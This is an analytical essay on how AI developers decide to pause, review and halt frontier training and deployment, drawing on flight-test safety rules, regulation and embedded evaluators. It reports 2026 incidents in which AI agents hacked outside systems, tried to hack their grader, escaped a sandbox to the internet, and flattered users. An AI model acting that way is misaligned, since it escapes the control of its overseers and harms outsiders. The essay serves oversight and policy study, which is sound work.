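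The two decisions apply at different approval points, with one delaying the start of a training run and the other holding back public releases. The pretraining delay has an earliest end date, which is easy to check but will arrive whether or not the security work is finished. The hold on releases lasts until the company's filters against misuse improve. A condition like this is better than a date if somebody has written down how good the filters must be and somebody outside the product team measures them.

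It isn't clear that any rule required either step. Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development if it clearly leads its competitors with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Outside the cases the policy lists, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A chief executive who can choose to stop work can usually choose to restart it, and the directors need not approve either decision in advance.

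The announcement came 11 days after the company went public. The day before the share sale, critics published a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, and by 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported this in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, so it is not a neutral source. Outside pressure may have influenced the timing. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Stopping releases so soon after selling shares is consistent with that, because it could easily have upset the new investors.

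The delay itself may do little to slow progress. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its own model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because the company's research continues during the delay, so the next run starts late but with better methods.

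A shorter wait that applies to every model has a larger effect in the same analysis. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company keeps to it throughout the coming acceleration. For the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, Lifland expects delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

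All these numbers are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the legal wait are based on the assumption that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so small effects suit his argument. Still, waits after every model would plausibly add up, unlike a single postponement.

Someone judging the six weeks as a safety measure would ask what the company repaired in that time, which is a different question from the forecasters'. A test team that grounds its fighter for six weeks to repair a crack has used the time well even if the whole programme finishes only two days late. Anthropic could show that it used its six weeks well by publishing, before pretraining starts, which weaknesses in security and alignment it meant to repair, which it did repair, and who checked.

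### How well reviewers judge safety work

All these arrangements assume that competent reviewers can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. There is little direct evidence on this.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a large amount of unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

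The Air Force wants its signers to see disagreements like this one. Both organisations had expert staff and much of the same evidence, and they agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a model had reached a threshold set in advance. METR published its view on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. That was too late to change how Anthropic used those models in July, though it could still inform later decisions. Anthropic's policy says the company will try to complete outside reviews before its board and Trust consider a report. This would help, but the executives could already have decided by then.

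The judgement also affects how much review a model gets. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a report on a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. If METR's doubts about the early warning threshold also applied to the "highly capable" threshold, the company could misjudge a model and, in good faith, skip a compulsory review.

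A company short of reviewers might want to use AI models as some of its reviewers. A model can look for gaps in a form, but its judgement of whether a set of safeguards is strong enough is harder to check. The company should not let models vote on the rating until it has compared their judgements with those of experienced reviewers.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and a board with several members can correct some of them. Suppose each reviewer picks the safer of two plans 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 84% of the time and a majority of five about 90%.

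Reviewers who trained in the same few laboratories, read the same papers and asked the same model to summarise the hazard analysis will tend to miss the same things, so five of them may be little better than one. The Center's requirement that each reviewer assess the risk separately helps only if they do so before anyone senior speaks. An AI company could go further by collecting written ratings before the meeting and asking at least one reviewer to read the original test results without any summary.

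## Giving an outside body the power to stop

When a commander at Edwards approves a dangerous flight, the people most likely to die are the crew, who know the danger and belong to the commander's organisation. The test range keeps most bystanders away. An AI developer's worst accidents would mostly hurt people who have never heard of the work. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's decision to give an unreleased model tools, and the organisations whose systems Claude entered had no say in how Anthropic set up its cybersecurity tests.

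*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus mentioned possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read this warning can decline to buy the shares, but they are exposed to the risk either way.

At Edwards Air Force Base, the person who signs to accept a test's risk at least commands the people exposed to it. An AI company's chief executive risks the lives and property of outsiders. This weakens the case for letting the organisation that runs a test accept its risk, and favours a signature from somebody who answers to those outsiders.

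The company's finances are another reason to give an outside body the power to stop. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can earn $100 million from a step that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and the step is profitable even if a court would make it pay everything it has. The threat of a lawsuit is a much better deterrent when the company could afford to pay for the damage. In his November essay, Amodei accepts that liability alone is not enough, but wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

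The developer knows far more about its model than any official does, which is a reason to let it decide when to stop, but that knowledge doesn't guarantee a better decision. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Authority to approve a trial could reasonably be divided according to who would bear the losses. If the worst outcome of the write-access trial is a few days of repairs to the company's own tools, the company can accept that risk itself. If the model might reach the weights or an outside network, somebody outside the company should have to agree. An outside body that handled only the second kind of case would have far fewer decisions to make, which matters because few people are qualified to make them.

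### The regulator in the manufacturer's aircraft

Before the FAA certifies a new civil aircraft, its pilots and engineers join the manufacturer on flights of the prototype to check that it meets the rules. Order 4040.26C, the October 2021 edition of the FAA's order on flight test risk, governs these flights.

The FAA accepts the residual risk for its own crew in a letter of authorization. The test's risk rating determines who approves the plan for controlling the risk. The project's own pilot or engineer can approve a low-risk plan. A medium-risk plan needs approval from a safety officer, or from another FAA test pilot or engineer who had no part in writing it. A high-risk plan needs approval from a section manager who is not flying the test.

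Many manufacturers have their own risk process. The FAA can formally accept a company's process if it meets the order's requirements, and FAA crews then follow the company's procedures. But the FAA must still review the risk assessment for each project, in case the company has missed a hazard, and it can always halt testing it thinks is unsafe. The risk level then determines how much review the test needs before it can resume. If the company changes its process, it must send the FAA the new version.

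An AI regulator could work in much the same way. It would examine a company's safety framework once, accept it or send it back, and then review the hazard analysis for each step that could hurt people outside the company. The company would still do most of the work. The regulator would need enough experts to spot a missing hazard, but fewer than it would need to write every analysis itself.

The arrangement has limits even in aviation. The order's severity scale covers injuries to the crew and damage to the aircraft but does not mention people on the ground. Certification flights also take place only after the manufacturer has flown the aircraft many times on its own. An AI regulator that got involved at the equivalent stage would be too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes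 the same point about tests of a model's final version.

The FAA also delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. It did so for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important concerns. An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to delegate too, and the developers employ most of the people it could delegate to.

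### How SpaceShipTwo got its waiver

A regulator with the power to refuse may not use it. SpaceShipTwo, a rocket-powered spaceplane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic, broke up over the Mojave Desert on 31 October 2014, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot.

The spaceplane's tail section was designed to pivot upwards to slow its return to the atmosphere. The co-pilot was supposed to unlock it at Mach 1.4 but did so at about Mach 0.8. At that speed the airflow forced the unlocked tail upwards without a command from either pilot, and the vehicle broke up.

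The National Transportation Safety Board (2015), in *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, found that Scaled's hazard analysis had assumed the pilots would operate the tail correctly every time. The analysis therefore didn't identify unlocking the tail too early as a hazard, and the Board concluded that Scaled had failed to protect against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle.

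Federal rules required the analysis to cover human error. The FAA's commercial space office nevertheless granted Scaled a permit in 2012 and renewed it in 2013. In July 2013, after realising that the analysis fell short, the office waived the requirement, although Scaled had not asked for a waiver. The office reasoned that the flights would not endanger the public, and cited precautions such as pilot training. According to the Board, the office never made sure that Scaled was taking those precautions, or worked out whether they would prevent a catastrophic mistake.

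The Board found several reasons for the poor review. The regulator's engineers had too little direct contact with Scaled's engineers and were under pressure to decide on applications within 120 days. Nobody had clearly distinguished protecting the public, which was the office's job, from making the mission itself safe. By law the office must also promote the commercial space industry.

The waiver did no harm to public safety, since nobody on the ground was hurt. That offers little reassurance about AI, which does expose the public to risk. A law on frontier AI could include the fairly simple safeguards that would have helped. The regulator's specialists should be able to question the company's engineers directly. A missed deadline should never count as approval. Anyone who waives a requirement should have to sign for it and check that the substitute precautions exist. And the agency that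 promotes the AI industry shouldn't decide whether to stop it.

### What the law lets authorities stop

Frontier developers have several legal duties to publish and report, but few authorities can make them stop. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and developers can show that they comply by signing its Code of Practice. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its terms.

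| Measure | What the developer does | What an authority can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Tells the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and about risks from internal use. | Nothing in advance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. |
| New York RAISE Act | Publishes a safety framework and reports incidents within 72 hours. | Nothing in advance. Fines reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations. |
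| EU AI Act | Evaluates the model, reduces systemic risks, secures the model and reports serious incidents. | The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, and fine one that refuses. |
| EU Code of Practice | Sends a report on the model before release, and decides whether the risk is acceptable before going further. | Nothing beyond the Act, since the developer makes that decision. |
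| White House Accord | Sets up internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors. | Nothing. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. |

New York came closest to going further than California. The bill its legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that made the law similar to California's.

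The only real power on this list to stop anything is the Commission's, and it applies only when a model is on the European market. If a company trains a model in California and uses it only on its own code, the Commission has nothing to withdraw from that market. The Code of Practice comes close to requiring a go/no-go decision, but leaves that decision to the developer that wants to continue.

The US government has mostly relied on agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, sometimes with their safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). A presidential order in June then created a voluntary scheme in which the government could examine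 some models for up to 30 days before release (the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

An earlier draft of that order had allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said that President Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI. Even the FAA's 120 days proved too short for a good review of SpaceShipTwo, and a new model may be harder to understand than a spaceplane. In August the government and the companies met again and produced another voluntary framework, which officials kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected to the secrecy.

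Under any of these schemes, a developer can release a model even after officials have found it dangerous and told the developer so. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

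### From blocking releases to blocking training

Amodei has published three proposals this year, and each would give outsiders more power than the one before. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, and suggested the FAA as a template for regulating them. Developers would have to submit any model above a certain amount of computing power to a qualified third party, which would test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's deployment.

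The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei acknowledged the standard objection that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and useless. He favoured transparency laws until 2026 for that reason, but now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify going further. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, because a government that can block a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

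The June plan would not have covered the unreleased model that breached Hugging Face. By September Amodei was treating that incident as a warning to the whole industry. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company, setting common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

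The November essay outlined a law based on this. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Lifland quotes the most far-reaching passage, in which Amodei says the government should be able to block both commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. The law would also impose the waiting period before a new model could help build its successors. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

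This is the first of the three plans to cover most of the approval points an AI company would need, but it lacks the Air Force's rule against approval by silence. A company could apparently start training once it had done its assessment, unless the government stepped in, so an understaffed or unsure agency would let the work go ahead by default. Requiring the agency's signature for the riskiest steps would fix this, but would also let a slow agency delay safe work. Lawmakers could limit these delays by requiring a signature for only a few steps.

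Amodei wants the process for blocking to be well defined and to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports the power to block but argues that the science of assessing AI risk is too weak for such a process, so officials will have to make judgements that people dispute. He would still rather rely on officials than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to enforce because an inspector can count chips without deciding whether a safety argument is convincing. But a cap limits careful and careless research equally, and a dangerous experiment may need very little computing power. A regulator could use a cap to control the overall pace of research and still require approval for particular steps.

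### Stopping everyone at once

A regulator in one country can stop only the companies within its reach. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request was modest, since a government could pay for the tools without ever agreeing on when to use them. But without such tools no government could check that another had kept its word, so they are worth developing before anyone reaches an agreement.

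The AI Futures Project wants to start with the pause. Lifland argues that AI companies should stop research on more capable models as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

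Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety research will take. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A domestic regulator could provide most of the delay needed if Amodei is right. But if the research takes as long as Lifland expects, the delay would use up the American lead before the researchers had finished, and the regulator would then come under heavy pressure to let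 the companies proceed. Nobody has good evidence on how long the research will take, which is a reason to begin negotiating with China now, since talks could take years. A domestic regulator would be useful either way.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have instead gone to court. On 12 November 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

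A court order would bind the companies without their consent, which no voluntary scheme can do. But California allows private plaintiffs to sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, which makes the law hard to use against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A judge would also be poorly placed to decide which training runs could safely resume, and the order would not cover developers outside the case. If the suit goes ahead, it may be more useful for what the companies have to disclose.

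### Who should set the pace

Sacks has attacked Amodei's plan from the opposite direction. He called the November proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is meant to control. Testing and audits cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so rules that Anthropic can easily afford might keep new competitors out.

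The charge has some force, because Anthropic already does much of what its chief executive wants the law to require. It applies less to the November plan than to the June one. A government that could block internal training would have power over Anthropic's most valuable work, and that power would affect only companies at the frontier. Exempting developers below a set amount of computing power, as Amodei suggested in June, would also protect most small companies. Whatever Amodei's motives, Sacks's preferred alternative leaves the same large companies to supervise themselves.

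Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, shares the suspicion about who benefits but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that the AI industry should not write its own rules even if its leaders mean well. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf would rather existing agencies used the powers they have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

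The Commission could do this without waiting for Congress. But it mainly deals with companies that deceive or harm consumers, usually after the fact, and has little experience judging whether a training run is safe. Karpf is more persuasive on who should hold the power than on how to use it. Lawmakers could borrow most of Amodei's outline and still reject Anthropic's choices about thresholds, evaluators and exemptions. They may soon have the chance, since *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

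### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the only part of these plans that companies have put into practice. Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

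Outside evaluation is meant to close the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. It names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

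Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the company's controls. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the team is allowed to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

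Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion, although he thinks OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily. OpenAI says the pilot fulfills the White House Accord, which asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator.

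None of these evaluators appears to have the power to stop anything. In Amodei's September plan, their job is to check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training. If METR thought a run at Anthropic was dangerous, it could tell the company's managers and later publish its view. That could still have an effect, because a company that had just gone public would want to avoid a public objection from its own evaluators. But a dangerous run might finish before the objection was published.

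Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings carry little weight in decisions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and ties that close might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

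Revocation seems the most serious concern, because even honest evaluators have a reason to go easier on a company that can remove them for being difficult. The staffing problem may also get worse, because METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he also thinks an evaluator who earns a fifth of that and sits beside its staff will eventually apply for one.

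Government supervisors also earn less than bankers, so a law wouldn't solve the pay problem. Banning evaluators from joining the company for a year or two after an assessment would help, and OpenAI's protocols already include some form of cooling-off period. A law could still give evaluators the right to stay in the building and an official who would hear their objections. That official, rather than the evaluators, would have the power to halt a run. This would keep rating the risk separate from deciding whether to continue, as in flight test.

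Banking also shows the risk of relying on legal powers alone. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to make it fix them. A law on frontier AI should therefore set a deadline for fixing each serious finding and name the work the company must stop if it misses that deadline.

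## Setting the conditions for stopping

Whoever has the power to stop an AI company's work, whether a duty engineer or a government official, needs to know when to use it. Flight testers settle this before take-off by writing abort criteria. An abort criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires an activity already under way to stop. For the modified fighter's high-speed flights, the arrangements for stopping would have six parts:

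1. A quantity that somebody measures, such as vibration at the wingtip.
2. A limit on that quantity, well below the level that could damage the wing.
3. A person entitled to call the stop, such as the engineer who watches the vibration display.
4. An action the crew has rehearsed. Here the pilot gently reduces speed.
5. A safe condition to return to, such as a speed at which the fighter has already flown smoothly.
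6. A rule for resuming, which at Edwards means the commander's signature.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) advises teams to agree on the exact words of the call to stop and on who may give it. "Abort" might end one test point, while "terminate" might trigger a system that permanently ends the flight. Anyone on the team who doubts that the safety margins still hold has an absolute obligation to call an abort, and must be able to do so without retribution. The committee also recommends that the whole team rehearse emergencies in a simulator, partly to check that people know their roles.

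An AI company needs the same care with words, because an engineer who shouts "kill it" could mean one session, one training run or every copy of a model.

### Unexpected test events

Abort criteria deal with dangers that the team foresaw. The Air Force Test Center also requires a stop when the team is surprised, and lists six kinds of unexpected test event, without claiming that the list is complete. Each has a fairly close counterpart in AI development:

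| Unexpected test event | Possible example at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Unplanned damage to the aircraft or its support equipment | A model corrupts shared code or disables part of its test environment. |
| Going past a safety limit | A training run uses more computing power than the approval allows. |
| An unfavourable departure from simulation or analysis | A model scores above the forecast range on a test of hacking skill. |
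| A hazard that occurs more often than anticipated | Staff expected one attempt a month to reach forbidden code, but see one a day. |
| A failed precaution that lets a hazard occur | A sandbox lets a model reach the internet. |
| A hazard whose causes nobody fully understands | A model takes a harmful action and nobody can explain why. |

If the test team suspects that an event has occurred, it puts the test on hold itself and then asks an independent test safety officer to confirm the event. If the officer confirms it, the affected test points stay on hold, but unrelated ones can continue if the team and the officer both agree. At an AI company, a sandbox failure would suspend every run that used the same kind of sandbox, while a run without tools could continue.

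The team can't lift the suspension itself. It has to write an amendment to the safety plan that describes the event, summarises the causes and explains how the team intends to resume. The chair of the safety review board may reconvene the board. Only the commander who approved the test, or a superior, can then let it restart. The 412th Test Wing (2023), which runs the tests at Edwards, treats the amendment as a major one and sends it to whoever signs for the highest risk level affected.

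It makes sense to let junior people stop a test but require a senior person to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually delays the test by only a few hours, while a mistaken restart can destroy an aircraft. Requiring a senior person also provides a check on the team that stopped the test, which most wants to finish it.

Two items on the list need adapting for AI. A manager may welcome a model that beats its forecast, so the approval should say that an unexpectedly good score on a dangerous skill counts as unfavourable. The last item is harder to adapt. Developers can rarely explain a model's behaviour fully, so applying the item literally would suspend a great deal of AI development. The Air Force lets the team give the cause as a hypothesis. A company could do the same if it also required the team to test the hypothesis before resuming. A crash in 2011 shows why that test matters.

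### Two warnings at Gulfstream

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a new business jet, crashed during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The crew had pulled one engine back to idle to simulate an engine failure. The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) found that the right wing had stalled because it met the air at too steep an angle. The wing lost lift, and the aircraft rolled until the wingtip hit the runway.

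The same wing had stalled on two earlier test flights, in November 2010 and March 2011. Both times the aircraft rolled by itself and the crew recovered. In November the team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and repeated the test immediately. In March the lead test engineer suspected a stall, but the wing's angle had stayed 1.5° below Gulfstream's predicted stall angle. He and a senior pilot therefore blamed the roll on a stability system that was switched off, and Gulfstream suspended take-offs with one engine idling until that system was working again.

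The two flights showed that Gulfstream's prediction was wrong. The March flight led to a stop, but the condition for resuming addressed the wrong cause. Gulfstream did not reconvene its safety review board after either flight. It had no formal system for reporting such events, and the NTSB thought that schedule pressure had probably contributed to the poor investigations.

The team also had an abort criterion, which the lead engineer announced the day before the crash. They were to discontinue a take-off if the nose rose to 11° at the start. But nobody in the trailer where engineers watched the data had the job of checking this. On the final take-off, the aircraft passed 11° and stalled a tenth of a second later at 11.2°. The stall warning came 1.7 seconds after the stall because Gulfstream had set it using the same faulty prediction.

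No one could have called an abort in a tenth of a second, so the useful time to stop was between take-offs, when someone could have compared the data with the predictions. An engineer in the trailer had reported after two runs that morning that the nose was high, but the lead engineer and the pilot dismissed the report.

Either of the earlier rolls would have counted as an unexpected test event under the Air Force's list. A commander might still have accepted the wrong explanation, but would have seen it in writing. A reviewer could also have asked what evidence ruled out a stall. Gulfstream adopted a similar rule after the crash. Its engineers now compare each take-off with a simulation at the test site. If they can't immediately find and correct the cause of a discrepancy, testing stops until they can explain it.

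### Limits for an AI company

An AI company would need separate arrangements for training, internal use and public use, because stopping has different effects in each. The limits in this table are invented, and a real company would set its own using the hazard analysis and the forecasts in the approval.

| Part of the abort | Training with tools | Internal use | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Outside connections; scores on tests of dangerous skills | Attempts to reach forbidden code; faults in the model's work | Serious harm traced to the model; how often its filters fail in tests |
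| Limit | Any unapproved connection; any score above the forecast range | One successful attempt, or three blocked ones in a day; twice as many faults as forecast | One confirmed case; a failure rate above the one in the approval |
| Who may stop it | An automatic system or anyone on duty | Any user for their own session; the duty engineer for everyone | The duty safety lead, without asking the product team |
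| Action | Cut off the tools, then halt the run | Withdraw write access, then end the sessions | Switch off the dangerous feature or withdraw the model |
| Safe condition | An earlier checkpoint that passed its tests | An older model with monitors tuned to it, or people | An older model that the company has kept ready |

In all three cases, restarting should need the approver's signature, as it does at Edwards.

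A training run is the easiest to stop because, unlike an aircraft in a test, it doesn't have to be brought home afterward. Developers save checkpoints, so they lose only the work since the last one. If a company saves a checkpoint every hour, the average loss is half an hour of training. Waiting for the next checkpoint before stopping the run would avoid that loss, but the model would keep its tools in the meantime.

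Choosing which checkpoint to return to is harder. When the fighter slows down, it returns to a speed at which the crew knows it is steady. But a model may have developed a bad behavior long before anyone noticed, in which case the last checkpoint has it too. Engineers would have to test older checkpoints until they found one without it, and they could easily miss a behavior that rarely appears.

Halting a run also doesn't undo what the model has already done to outsiders, so the rehearsed action should include telling them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government site for health statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but a website's owners can't check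 their own systems for damage if they don't know about the incident.

Internal use is almost as easy to stop technically, but stopping it interrupts many more people. At a company where AI writes most of the code, ending every session could halt much of the engineering. A duty engineer who expects that disruption will hesitate. The company should practise stopping, perhaps by having each team work with the older model for one day a quarter. Managers would then find out before an emergency if a team can't manage a day without the new model.

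Loss of monitoring should also be an abort criterion. If the monitor breaks and the model keeps working, nobody will know whether the model has crossed the other limits. The same applies if the monitor is running but is hours behind.

Once a model is in public use, the company can often stop one part of the service and leave the rest running. It might turn off the model's web access while people continue to use it for writing, or move customers to an older model. Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself do harm if a customer has built it into something important, such as a hospital's software. Keeping the older model available makes it easier to act quickly.

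Abort criteria no longer work once other people have a model's weights. The company can't recall downloaded copies, and after a theft it can only replace its keys and warn the authorities. For an open release, abort criteria are therefore effective only before publication. A company could first offer the model for several months through its own service, from which it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights only if no limit has been crossed. This build-up would be reasonable but imperfect, because people who download a model can retrain it to do things the company's service never allowed.

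### What companies have stopped

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a good example of stopping public use. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI says it finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

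OpenAI had a safe condition to return to, since the previous version was ready, but it had no measured quantity on which to base a decision to stop. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's tests for deciding on a release measured flattery. Because the testers had no limit to point to, good scores on other tests outweighed their doubts.

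Stops during training became more common in 2026. OpenAI paused research runs that used tools after its model breached Hugging Face in July. In August, it suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). Anthropic paused some training in September, after its own agents had hacked outside systems. In two other cases, the companies decided not to start rather than to stop partway. Anthropic later delayed training, though no incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

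On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment reached the internet. TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

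OpenAI had most of the parts of an abort, including the right measurement, a limit and a working alarm. But the shutdown failed, and the person who acknowledged the alert either didn't know the run was still going or didn't stop it. A full rehearsal, in which staff trigger a harmless alert and check that a real run ends, would probably have exposed the faulty shutdown. It would also have shown whether the person on duty knew what to do next.

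Later that week OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most capable models. It said the work would resume after it validated its fixes and did more adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack the safeguards. TechSpot doesn't report who ordered the pause, who could end it, or what result would count as a pass. At Edwards the team would already know who ordered the pause and who could end it, and the result needed to pass would be in the amendment.

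OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet. It plans a new run with better alignment measures. The company loses all the computing time it spent on the model, but it doesn't have to work out which checkpoint was safe, and it won't be tempted to explain the incident away to save the run.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach proved insufficient. In the Air Force's terms, September's escape was a failed precaution. The people who let the work resume in August relied on safeguards that lasted only a few weeks. Perhaps nobody could have found the remaining gap then, but whoever approves the next restart has reason to ask for stronger evidence.

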